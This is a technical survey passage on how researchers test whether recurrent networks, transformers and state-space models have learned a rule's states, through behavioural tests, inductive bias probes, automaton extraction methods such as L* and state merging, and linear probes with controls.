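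For the distinction test, the two prefixes lead to different states. Let B be the set of minimal separating continuations, which are legal after the first prefix and illegal after the second, and become illegal only at their last symbol. For "((((" and "((", B includes ")))" and "())))". Let B_m be the corresponding set for the model, with "accepted" in place of "legal". Then

recall = the share of B that the model accepts after the first prefix and rejects after the second

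precision = the share of B_m that is legal after the first prefix and illegal after the second

A model that merges the two depths accepts the same continuations after both prefixes, so its recall is 0.

Neither test compares hidden states. A correct model therefore passes the compression test even if it stores equivalent histories differently, as the bracket construction with one memory slot per depth does.

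Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. They also tested existing transformers trained on Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs on 64 squares.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
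| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Almost every turn the Manhattan models predicted was legal, and linear probes recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The random-walk model separated different states almost perfectly but treated equivalent histories differently in half the cases. These failures appeared only in longer continuations. When continuations were limited to one token, the model's compression score was 100%, meaning it treated all the equivalent histories tested alike.

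The scores also predicted how often the models could complete a game legally after a disruption. When the experimenters replaced 10% of each Othello model's moves with random legal ones, the model trained on synthetic games still completed 97% of games legally, while the model trained on championship games completed 5%.

All of these models were transformers, but the tests use only next-token probabilities and would work unchanged on a recurrent model. The compression score is strict, though, because a pair of prefixes fails if even one token has probability 0.011 after one prefix and 0.009 after the other. A low score therefore shows that the model treats equivalent histories differently, but not by how much.

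### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test a model's inductive bias by examining what it learns when given a new task. Inductive bias is the tendency to prefer some generalizations over others when several fit the data. They argue that a model that has learned a rule should prefer functions that depend only on the rule's state.

1. Give each state of the rule a random label, 0 or 1, so that equivalent histories always share a label.
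2. Sample 100 histories with their labels, and fine-tune a copy of the trained model to predict the label from the history.
3. Record the copy's predictions on other histories.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies, each starting from the same trained model.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of histories across all the copies.

Write q(w) for the rule's state after history w, and f_D for the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. The two measures are

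R-IB = Pr( f_D(w) = f_D(w′) given q(w) = q(w′) )

D-IB = 1 − Pr( f_D(w) = f_D(w′) given q(w) ≠ q(w′) )

R-IB measures whether the copies give equivalent histories the same prediction, and D-IB measures whether they give different predictions for histories that lead to different states. Both are necessary, because a model that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0.

Parity gives a small worked case. Suppose that the fine-tuning data contain only the histories 0 (even) and 1 (odd), and that the test histories are 00 and 11 (both even) and 01 (odd). One learner generalizes by parity. Another goes by the last symbol, and so gives 11 the label it saw for 1. There are four possible labelings:

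| Label for even | Label for odd | Parity learner on 00, 11, 01 | Last-symbol learner on 00, 11, 01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The parity learner gives 00 and 11 the same prediction in all four rows, so its R-IB is 1. The last-symbol learner does so in two rows, so its R-IB is 0.5. For D-IB, we compare 01 with each even history. The parity learner's predictions differ in four of the eight comparisons, giving 0.5. This is the best possible result here, because two states receive the same random label half the time. The last-symbol learner's predictions differ in only two comparisons, giving 0.25. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that a perfect model gets 1 and an uninformative model gets 0.

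### Results on a line and on Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to five architectures on two tasks, a lattice and Othello. In the lattice task, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions, and cannot step off either end. In Othello, the state is the board. After next-token training, every architecture's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the lattice and at least 99.2% in Othello. The table gives the rescaled scores and, in brackets, those of untrained networks fine-tuned on the same labels.

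| Architecture | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 (0.346) | 0.803 (0.749) | 0.632 (0.228) | 0.797 (0.990) |
| LSTM | 0.782 (0.456) | 0.921 (0.718) | 0.563 (0.438) | 0.610 (0.681) |
| Transformer | 0.483 (0.268) | 0.677 (0.742) | 0.703 (0.708) | 0.624 (0.843) |
| Mamba | 0.571 (0.260) | 0.866 (0.771) | 0.682 (0.303) | 0.728 (0.929) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 (0.244) | 0.864 (0.785) | 0.653 (0.468) | 0.694 (0.896) |

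On the lattice, next-token training raised both scores for all four recurrent architectures, and the LSTM came closest to the rule. Scores fell as the line grew from two to five positions.

In Othello, training raised R-IB for the recurrent architectures but lowered D-IB for all five. The trained models grouped more histories together, including histories that lead to different boards. The untrained RNN's D-IB of 0.990 is not evidence that it represented the board, because its R-IB was only 0.228, which means it also gave different predictions to many histories that lead to the same board.

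The researchers took the Othello histories from 210 ten-move openings, all reorderings of one another that end in the same board, and from the shorter histories inside them. They chose this set because two histories with the same board in ordinary games nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a model could have scored well by comparing lists of moves.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping histories by the set of legal next moves, which different boards can share, rather than by the board itself. They computed D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. The scores were 0.485 and 0.729 for Mamba, and 0.521 and 0.798 for the RNN. Every architecture scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, and the same was true on the lattice, where the three middle positions allow the same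 moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the board itself, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right legal moves.

Legal moves explain only part of the grouping. D-IB for boards with the same legal moves was about 0.5, but it would have been near 0 if the models had grouped boards by legal moves alone.

### What fine-tuning can and cannot reveal

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the probe may measure what a model learns during fine-tuning rather than what it stored beforehand. Starting from the same original Mamba model, the Othello scores changed with the number of labelled examples used for fine-tuning. R-IB was 0.821 and D-IB 0.456 with 10 examples, compared with 0.654 and 0.864 with 500.

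Vafa and colleagues accept that they are studying a learning algorithm, not a fixed model. They argue that this is the right thing to study because people use large pretrained models as a starting point for new tasks. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes a similar view, that a system which had learned something about the world "would need to adapt". Vafa and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all learners perform equally well on average over all possible functions. Every learner must therefore favour some functions, and those functions show its assumptions about the world.

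They argue that many quantities may be readable from the same activations, and that an ordinary probe cannot show which of them the model uses. Probe results also depend on how the researcher describes the state. In Othello, for example, labelling discs by colour gives different results from labelling them by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. The inductive bias probe depends only on which histories share a state.

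High scores are better evidence than low ones of what a model stores. The labels are random, so a model can give matching predictions to unfamiliar equivalent histories only if it already groups them or learns to do so from 100 examples. The untrained networks help check the second possibility.

Low scores can have other causes. For example, a network that solves parity with a running count could score low because fine-tuning on a few examples doesn't teach it to decode the count. The Othello models had stored more about the board than their D-IB suggests. The pretrained Mamba-2 reached 97.0% accuracy when fine-tuned to report which colour had more discs, compared with 82.1% for one without pretraining. Next-token training improved accuracy on this task for every architecture.

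### Withholding part of the rule

Another way to tell a rule from a memorised table is to test the model on combinations left out of training. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (Lee, 2026) does this with pairs of neighbouring symbols. The rule is S3 × S3, which describes two separate arrangements of three objects, with 36 joint states, and four symbols act on it. Two of the symbols, a₀ and a₂, are never adjacent in the eight-symbol training strings. Every test string contains both a₀a₂ and a₂a₀.

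In principle, this split does not hide any part of the rule's transition table, because other histories can lead to the same state as one ending in a₀, and a₂ may follow those histories. A model that treats equivalent histories alike should therefore handle the new pair correctly, while a model that has memorised the effects of symbol pairs should fail.

One model in the study rounds its final state to the nearest of the 36 group elements. It was right on all 250 test strings of 1,048,576 symbols. A GRU and a state-space model stayed near the chance rate of 1 in 36, even with a similar readout. The result was the same when the withheld pair came from a single S3, where the order of the two symbols matters.

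This is weak evidence about GRUs and state-space models in general. The ones tested had only 200 training strings and also scored at chance on a separate order-sensitive task with six possible answers, so the withheld pair may not have caused the failure. The successful model had extra training signals that specified each symbol's effect on the state and imposed relations of the group. If it learns each symbol's update correctly, combining the updates gives the right result for any pair, including the withheld one. Lee does not disclose how that model represents its state, and says the experiment does not show unsupervised discovery of the group law.

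A harsher test removes entries from the transition table. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) withheld one or two of the four operations at every state from training. Across 18 trained models, accuracy was at least 97.7% on the transitions seen in training and at most 0.7% on the withheld ones. But a failure like this is hard to interpret unless the remaining entries determine the missing ones.

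In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) used worlds with 1,024 states that obey a law, for example that the action R undoes the action L. If L leads from state 2 to state 1, R must lead from 1 back to 2, even if that transition never appears in training. They withheld 10% of one action's transitions and trained transformers, GRUs, LSTMs and state-space models on two-step paths.

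When the input included the intermediate state, all the architectures fitted the transitions in the training data but recovered under 1% of the withheld ones that followed from a law of this kind. In 90% of their errors, the LSTMs predicted the state that a different action would have produced. When the experimenters hid the intermediate state, so that the model had to combine two actions internally, average accuracy on withheld transitions rose to 96% for three laws: that one action undoes another, that two actions commute, and that one action equals two others in sequence.

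Detkov and Thomson explain the difference with a linear model. Each state s has a vector x_s, each action a has a matrix M_a, and a matrix U reads the answer from U M_a x_s. If the model always receives the intermediate state, M_a x_s only has to be readable by U and can be in a different code from the input vectors. If the intermediate state is hidden, M_a x_s has to serve as the input to the next action. This pushes training towards

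M_a x_s = x_{a(s)}

where a(s) is the state that follows s under a. The equation is a linear form of the transition condition. Once it holds on enough of the seen transitions, going out by L and back by R returns every vector to itself, so M_R M_L must be the identity matrix. The law then extends to the transitions that were missing from training.

Experiments on parity and permutations usually give a recurrent model only the symbols, which is already the more favourable arrangement. But hiding the intermediate state did not help with every law. In worlds where repeating one action three, four or five times returns to the start, no architecture recovered the withheld transitions. Training a GRU, an LSTM and a state-space model for ten times as long left their accuracy at or near zero.

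## Extracting an automaton from a trained network

Behavioural tests check whether a model follows a known rule. Automaton extraction instead uses the trained network to produce a finite automaton, which a researcher can draw as a diagram and compare with the rule. Some methods build the automaton from the positions of hidden states, and others almost entirely from the network's outputs. This choice affects how much the automaton reveals about the network's internals.

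### Clustering hidden states

Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and others developed the first extraction methods in the 1990s. They expected the hidden states of a well-trained network to gather in separate clusters, with each cluster corresponding to a state of the rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the general recipe:

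1. Run the network on many strings, record the hidden state after every symbol, and group these hidden states into clusters.
2. For each cluster and each symbol, find the cluster that the network moves to next.
3. Treat the clusters as states of an automaton, and use a standard algorithm to merge those that accept exactly the same continuations.

In *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) formed the clusters by dividing each hidden unit's range into bins, as Wang and colleagues recount. With two bins that meet at 0.5, the hidden state (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0). Each additional unit doubles the number of possible clusters, so a network with 100 units has 2^100. Later work often used k-means instead, which places a chosen number k of centres among the hidden states and assigns each hidden state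 to the nearest centre.

The usual test set is the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages over two symbols. The state counts below exclude the dead state, which an automaton enters once no continuation of the string can be accepted.

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only ones | 1 |
| 2 | Repetitions of 10 | 2 |
| 3 | No odd run of ones followed by an odd run of zeros | 4 |
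| 4 | No three zeros in a row | 3 |
| 5 | An even number of zeros and an even number of ones | 4 |
| 6 | Number of zeros minus number of ones is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | Zeros, then ones, then zeros, then ones (any block may be empty) | 4 |

Grammars 3, 5 and 6 require counting modulo 2 or 3. Sarrof and colleagues' theorem implies that standard Mamba can recognize the other four grammars at every string length, but not these three.

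Wang and colleagues trained second-order networks, which update the hidden state by applying a matrix specific to each input symbol and then a squashing function. They trained ten networks per grammar and ran k-means on each network's hidden states with k from 3 to 15, making 130 extractions per grammar. The extracted automaton was fully accurate in 100% of extractions for grammar 1, 50% for grammar 3 and 75% on average. Small values of k caused many of the failures. If one cluster covers two states of the rule, the same symbol can lead from that cluster to two different clusters, and the method keeps only the more frequent transition.

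Because the training data contained no strings shorter than three symbols, several of the automata also had extra states that served only to reject such strings.

### Illusory automata

Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, warned that extraction can return a finite automaton that does not really describe the network. One cause is sensitivity to initial conditions, where tiny differences between hidden states grow over time. For example, suppose a network's hidden state is a number between 0 and 1, and every symbol doubles it and drops the whole-number part. If the range is divided into a low half and a high half, 0.1 moves to 0.2, which is still low, but 0.3 moves to 0.6, which is high. The network is deterministic, yet the transition between halves looks random. Smaller regions do not fix this, because a difference of 0.0001 grows to about 0.1 in ten steps.

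Wang and colleagues responded by starting their ten networks from different random hidden states. Once k was large enough, the accuracy of the extracted automata varied little. This shows that extraction can work reliably on networks trained on these grammars, but not whether nearby hidden states in a given network move apart. Reporting how many observed transitions the majority vote discarded would be a more direct check.

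An automaton can also be more accurate than the network it came from. After 40 passes through the training data for grammar 4, one network classified every short test string correctly but fewer than 1% of strings with 200 symbols. The automaton that Wang and colleagues extracted from it classified all of the long strings correctly, and they suggest using extracted automata to improve performance on long sequences. However, this automaton misdescribes the network's behaviour on almost all strings of length 200. The clustering used strings of up to 15 symbols, and the automaton applies the network's behaviour on those strings to strings of any length, although the network behaves differently on long ones.

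An extracted automaton needs two scores, one for agreement with the rule and one for agreement with the network. The second, called fidelity, is the one that matters for interpretability.

### Learning an automaton from queries

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses the network as a teacher for L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a regular language through two types of query. A membership query tests whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is exactly right and, if not, returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

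Membership queries are easy because they only require running the network on the string. L* records the results in a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. If two histories have identical rows, L* treats them as reaching the same state. This is the Myhill–Nerode definition of equivalent histories, restricted to a finite list of continuations.

Equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues approximate them by dividing the hidden-state space into regions:

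1. Start with a very coarse division of the space.
2. Run the network and the proposed automaton side by side on longer and longer histories, and record which automaton state occurs with each region.
3. If the network and the automaton classify a history differently, return it to L* as a counterexample.
4. If one region occurs with two different automaton states, choose a continuation that the automaton accepts from only one of them. Append it to both histories and run the network on the two resulting strings.
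5. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either string, return that string as a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the network itself distinguishes the two histories, so split the region and start exploring again.
6. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the automaton.

Suppose, for example, that a network is trained on the two-state parity rule, which accepts strings with an odd number of ones. Its hidden state counts ones but stops at 2, and the network accepts a string when the count is 1. It is then correct on strings with up to two ones and wrong on strings with three.

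L* first runs the network on the empty string, which it rejects, and on 1, which it accepts. These become two states. The network accepts 10 and rejects 0 and 11, so L* proposes the ordinary parity automaton, with states even and odd. The equivalence check then goes as follows:

| Regions of the hidden state | Histories that share a region | Network's classification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region | empty string (even) and 1 (odd) | rejects, accepts | Agrees with the automaton; split at 0.5 |
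| Below and above 0.5 | 1 (odd) and 11 (even) | accepts, rejects | Agrees with the automaton; split at 1.5 |
| Three regions | 11 (even) and 111 (odd) | rejects, rejects | Automaton accepts 111; return it as a counterexample |

No extra continuation is needed here because the automaton already classifies even and odd differently. After receiving 111, L* adds the continuation 1 to its table:

| History | With nothing added | With 1 added |
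|---|---|---|
| empty string | reject | accept |
| 1 | accept | reject |
| 11 | reject | reject |

The rows for the empty string and 11 no longer match. L* proposes an automaton with three states, one for each region, and the check accepts it. This automaton accepts strings with exactly one 1, which is what the network computes instead of parity. For the sign-flipping solution, the check would have accepted the parity automaton after a single split between 1 and −1.

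In a large network, Weiss and colleagues split regions with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Each split adds one region, except the first, which cuts along up to ten coordinates at once so that the check does not accept a tiny automaton too early.

The method runs the network on each string before returning it as a counterexample, so every counterexample is a real disagreement between the automaton and the network. Every state in the automaton therefore reflects a distinction the network makes on actual inputs. However, an automaton that passes the check can still differ from the network on strings the exploration did not reach.

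### Accuracy, run time and hidden errors

Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU on each of the seven Tomita grammars and recovered every automaton in under two seconds. They then trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on random regular languages with five or ten states and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 cases the method settled on exactly the target language. For the GRUs trained on ten-state languages, the automata agreed with their networks on an average of at least 99.8% of random strings at every tested length up to 1,000, though one of these automata had 155 states. In another case, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its LSTM poorly.

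The older binning method did not finish within 1,000 seconds on the networks for ten-state languages. It often produced automata with more than 60,000 states, and these still lacked the transitions needed to process most long strings.

The method also found errors in networks that had scored 100% on both their training and test sets. Each of the following extractions ran for 400 seconds without reaching agreement. The times listed are how long the method took to find the string shown.

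| Language | String wrongly accepted | Search time | States in last automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 25.net | 1.6 s | 134 |
| Letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | aca11 | 85.4 s | 118 |
| Simple lists in JSON, a data format | a list with no closing bracket | 8.6 s | 441 |

For the language of ordered digits, L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds, but the check rejected it because the network did not follow the correct rule. A researcher who had stopped there would have had an automaton that described the language but not the network. In the email example, the last automaton did not describe the network either, since its accuracy on the training set was close to chance. The misclassified strings are still valid evidence because anyone can confirm them by running the network. Random sampling found no misclassified strings for the email network in the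 same 400 seconds.

Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) compared L* with clustering on more than 3,000 networks in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, and favoured clustering. On fully trained Tomita networks, both methods gave similarly accurate automata, but L* sometimes returned more than 200 states for grammar 5, which needs four, while clustering usually returned fewer than ten. They also stopped training some networks early, at about 85% accuracy. For grammars 3 and 7, L* failed to extract a valid automaton from these partly trained LSTMs and GRUs, while clustering remained fairly stable.

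Part of this advantage comes from what Dave and colleagues measured. They extracted five automata per network by clustering and kept the one that did best on a validation set, which favours automata that resemble the intended rule. They also counted it as a success when an automaton had close to the same number of states as the rule. But a network that gets 15% of strings wrong does not follow the rule, and an accurate description of its errors may need many states. A small automaton could therefore be closer to the rule than a large one but describe the network less accurately. The instability of L* is still a practical problem, because an automaton with 200 states explains little even if it is faithful.

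### Merging states from a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, avoid both equivalence queries and the need to choose the number of clusters in advance. They run the network on a few hundred strings and build a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix. Every state carries the network's decision to accept or reject that prefix, along with the hidden state. The method then merges two tree states if the network gives the same decision for both and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction:

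cos(h₁, h₂) > 1 − κ

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and κ is a small tolerance, usually 0.01.

For grammar 2, the string 1010 gives a tree with a state for each of the prefixes empty, 1, 10, 101 and 1010. If the hidden states after 1 and 101 are almost parallel, those two states merge. If the hidden states after the three accepted prefixes (empty, 10 and 1010) are also almost parallel, those states merge too, and the tree becomes a loop that accepts any number of repetitions of 10. Without merging, the automaton could not generalize, because the prefix tree only stores the strings it was built from.

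The tolerance makes sense for tanh networks whose coordinates have all saturated near −1 or 1. With 100 such coordinates, flipping one changes the cosine from 1 to 0.98. A threshold of 0.99 therefore merges two vectors only if all their signs match. When Merrill and Tsilivis raised κ to 0.5 on grammar 2, the method merged too many states and returned an automaton that accepted only the empty string.

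With 300 strings of length ten, the method recovered the correct automaton for grammars 1 to 6 in every run. For grammar 7 it did so in three of five runs, and its average accuracy was 99.6%, compared with 57% for k-means. Merrill and Tsilivis also extracted automata at successive stages of training (see "Training experiments on how an automaton forms and what can hide it").

The cosine test would work poorly for some other networks because it ignores the length of a vector. If a network stored a counter that grows along one direction, the test would treat all the counter's values as identical. Merrill and Tsilivis recommend the method mainly for simple recurrent networks and GRUs. For LSTMs, which can count, they suggest extracting an automaton with a counter instead.

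### Lattice automata for very large alphabets

All of these methods need a separate transition for every input symbol, which is impossible if the inputs are real numbers. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends state merging to this case. It labels each transition with an interval, or with a box of intervals if the input is a vector, so one transition can cover infinitely many inputs.

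The user first divides the input space into a finite number of classes. The method builds a prefix tree in which inputs from the same class follow the same branch, and it widens the interval on a transition to include each new input. It also gives each tree state a box, which it widens to contain every hidden state recorded there. It decides which tree states to merge by applying the cosine test to the centres of their boxes.

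Slimi and colleagues turned the Tomita grammars into languages of real numbers by replacing one symbol with numbers from 0 to 10 and the other with negative numbers down to −10. For all seven grammars, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on every test string and had the same number of states as the original grammars.

This benchmark doesn't test the difficult choice of how to divide the inputs into classes. Its languages depend only on whether a number is negative, so the right classes are obvious. The method can show that a division is too coarse, because two sequences with the same classes in the same order will then get different outputs, but the user must find a better division.

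### From hidden states to Python code

An automaton with a thousand states may follow a rule that fits on one line. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) try to recover such a rule with MIPS, a method that converts a recurrent network into a short Python program.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that solves the task with perfect test accuracy. Its weights usually look random, partly because many sets of weights compute the same function. If the update is h_t = W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b and the output depends on U h_t, any invertible matrix A gives an equivalent network:

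h′ = Ah, W′ = AWA⁻¹, V′ = AV, b′ = Ab, U′ = UA⁻¹

MIPS chooses A so that the coordinates of the hidden state interact as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. For a network that sums the last five inputs, this replaced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483 with one that passes the inputs along five variables and adds them up.

Next, MIPS looks for integers or bits in the hidden states. Suppose the hidden state is one number and takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2, and MIPS replaces them with 1, 2, 4 and 5. It searches for a grid in a similar way when the hidden state has several dimensions. If the hidden states form 2^b clusters instead, MIPS tries every way of assigning b-bit strings to the clusters and keeps the assignment that gives the shortest program.

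The update and the output are now lookup tables of integers or bits, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them. In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS decoded as an output bit and a carry bit. With c and d as the incoming digits and b as the old carry, it found

new output = b XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

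The code that MIPS extracted from the network adds binary numbers by the method taught in school. Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that the code works for numbers of any length. The proof covers only the code, and the evidence that the code matches the network still comes from the hidden states that MIPS observed.

MIPS produced a program with 100% accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks. It succeeded on parity, addition modulo 3 and the cumulative sum, but failed on addition modulo 4 to 8, balanced brackets and the running maximum. Since Michaud and colleagues had discarded any task that their networks could not learn, all 30 failures happened during extraction.

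The MIPS paper describes two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity distorted the grid of hidden states, so the lookup table contained a few wrong integers and no simple formula fitted it, though people could still recognise the intended function. Other networks, such as those that output the most frequent number so far, stored information in continuous values, which MIPS cannot turn into integers or bits.

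### What a faithful automaton reveals about the network

L* builds its automaton from the network's classifications and uses hidden states only to search for counterexamples. It would therefore return the same automaton for the sign-flipping solution to parity and for the plain counter, as long as the search stays within the range where the counter works.

Clustering and state merging also require nearby hidden states to mostly behave alike. K-means would do badly on the plain counter, since neighbouring counts have opposite parity and would often land in the same cluster. Successful extraction is therefore evidence about the geometry of the hidden space, but a network may still have learned the rule if these methods fail. "Decoding the rule's state from hidden activations" discusses whether a linear function can recover the states.

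The final automaton also omits some distinctions in the network's hidden states. Minimization merges states that accept the same continuations, including groups of hidden states that are far apart in the network. Researchers studying how the network stores equivalent histories therefore need the automaton from before this step. Van Rossem and Saxe use an especially fine-grained version, in which every distinct hidden vector is a separate state.

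An extracted automaton does not identify which components the network uses to compute its output. Clustering uses the whole hidden vector, which may include copies of the state that do not affect the output, like the unused parity coordinate described earlier. MIPS comes closer, because each variable in its program corresponds to a direction in the hidden space. But its formulas summarise a lookup table, and when a multilayer network computes the update, they do not show how that network produces the table. Identifying the components and explaining how they compute the update requires interventions or an analysis of the weights.

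None of these experiments used Mamba or DeltaNet. L* should work on them with little change, because it needs only a way to update the full state and classify it. Weiss and colleagues already join the hidden states of all layers into one vector. For Mamba, that vector would also have to include the recent tokens in each short convolution. Otherwise, the same recorded state could lead to different next states on the same symbol, and the method would refine its partition when the actual problem was missing information. MIPS would need more changes, because its simplification assumes a single matrix W, while Mamba's matrix depends on the token.

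Some researchers now train networks so that extraction works well. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) modifies the architecture and training of a recurrent network to extract accurate transducers, which are automata that turn one string into another. This is useful if the transducer is the goal, but it provides little evidence about how an ordinary network stores a rule.

### When the behaviour is not regular

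No finite automaton can recognize balanced brackets nested to unlimited depth, but a method that extracts automata will still return one. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced brackets mixed with letters, with nesting up to depth 11. Each automaton that L* produced was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. After 400 seconds, the automata for both networks were correct to depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When random sampling replaced the hidden-state partition, L* reached only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM.

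The depth-8 automaton is nearly perfect in accuracy, but the sequence of proposed automata is more informative about the network. They grew by one level of nesting at a time, which suggests that the method was copying a counter piece by piece. Eventually the search found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, and the next automaton no longer matched the rule for balanced brackets up to any fixed depth. So the GRU had learned something close to a counter over a limited range, with errors beyond it.

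Every digital network is technically a finite automaton, so "not regular" here means that a counter or stack describes the network's behaviour over the tested range much more briefly than a list of states does. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén argue that recurrent networks can learn to predict non-regular languages and generalize in ways that go beyond finite automata. They attribute this to how the activations move through the hidden space, in contrast to networks that have a fixed region for each state of a finite rule.

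A program with integer variables can describe a network of this kind compactly. For the cumulative sum, MIPS needs only a variable that grows with each input, while an automaton needs a new state for every possible total. But Python's integers have no upper limit, unlike the network's numbers. The program may remain correct at lengths where the network fails, like the automata that outperformed their networks on long strings, so researchers have to test its fidelity at those lengths too.

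## Decoding the rule's state from hidden activations

Two networks can yield the same automaton but store its states in very different ways. Probes directly examine how a network stores these states, and a successful probe is a candidate for the state map.

### How to train a probe

1. Run the trained model on many strings without changing its weights, and record a vector after every symbol.
2. Run the rule's automaton on the same strings, and label each vector with the automaton's state.
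3. Set some of the strings aside for testing.
4. Fit a classifier to the rest. The usual choice is logistic regression, which gives each state q a score w_q · h + b_q and predicts the state with the highest score.
5. Measure how often the classifier is right on the strings set aside.

In *Refit the Probe*, a stronger penalty on large weights cut the probe's accuracy at one layer from 97.8% to 41.8%, so a low score can result from how the probe was trained. The experimenters split the data by whole strings, so that no string contributed vectors to both training and testing. But a recurrent model produces the same vector whenever it reads the same prefix, so two strings that start the same way can still put identical vectors in both sets. After three bits there are only eight possible vectors, and all of them probably appear in the training data, so accuracy is more informative at later positions.

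What a probe can show also depends on which vector it reads. *Refit the Probe* used the output that each layer passes upwards, not the state that the layer carries to the next token. Decoding the rule's state from that output shows that the model has computed it by that layer, but not in what form the recurrence carries it forward. Accuracy varies a lot between layers, as the next section describes.

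### Why an unrestricted decoder proves nothing

Consider a hidden state of one number that starts at 0 and follows

h_t = (h_{t-1} + x_t) / 2

On the string 1011 it takes the values 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.8125. In binary, 0.8125 is 0.1101, which is the input in reverse. A decoder that adds these digits modulo 2 returns the parity whenever the digits fit in the available precision. This decoder also satisfies the transition condition, because reading a 1 adds one more 1 to the digits, even though the update itself does not compute parity.

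Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A linear probe, however, cannot read parity from a state that stores the strings 00, 10, 01 and 11 as the values 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Their parities are even, odd, odd and even, so no single threshold separates them.

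The restriction also has a drawback, since a linear probe would miss parity in the plain counter described earlier. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its summary of the probing literature that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the location probed.

### Controls for a successful probe

A linear probe can decode a rule's state from a network that hasn't learned the rule. A network with 100 hidden units and random weights will usually map the 63 bit strings of up to five symbols to points that a linear classifier can divide into any two groups, including odd and even parity. Researchers therefore need far more distinct strings than hidden units. They should also fit the same probe to an untrained network of the same architecture, because only the improvement over that network is evidence of what training added.

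Random labels test how much the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech tags in ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. For the control, they gave each word one random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so a probe could do well only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
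|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score equally well on the real tags, but the nonlinear one could have learned almost any labelling of the words. Accuracy on random tags also depends on the vectors the probe reads. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model, so selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone.

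This control is useless for parity, because a probe can easily memorise a label for each of two symbols. *Refit the Probe* instead shuffled whole sequences of labels between strings. Accuracy then fell to the level of guessing from position alone, about 50% for parity, 24% for bracket depth and 18% for S3, while most probes trained on the real labels were close to 100%. But if the control probe is scored on new strings, even a very powerful probe couldn't beat guessing, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the input. The shuffle can expose leaks between training and test data, but it doesn't measure how much of the rule the probe computes for itself. A closer analogue of Hewitt and Liang's control would give every possible block of the last few symbols a fixed random label.

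Some quantities, such as bracket depth, are easy to decode because they only track a count. *Refit the Probe* therefore also tested for the type of the innermost open bracket, which differs between "([" and "[(" at the same depth. The probe had to predict this type just after a closing bracket had exposed a bracket opened at least eight symbols earlier. Guessing between two types gives 50% accuracy, but a probe given only the counts of each symbol reached 75.5%. The experimenters then built a test set in which neither these counts nor the last four symbols gave any information about the answer.

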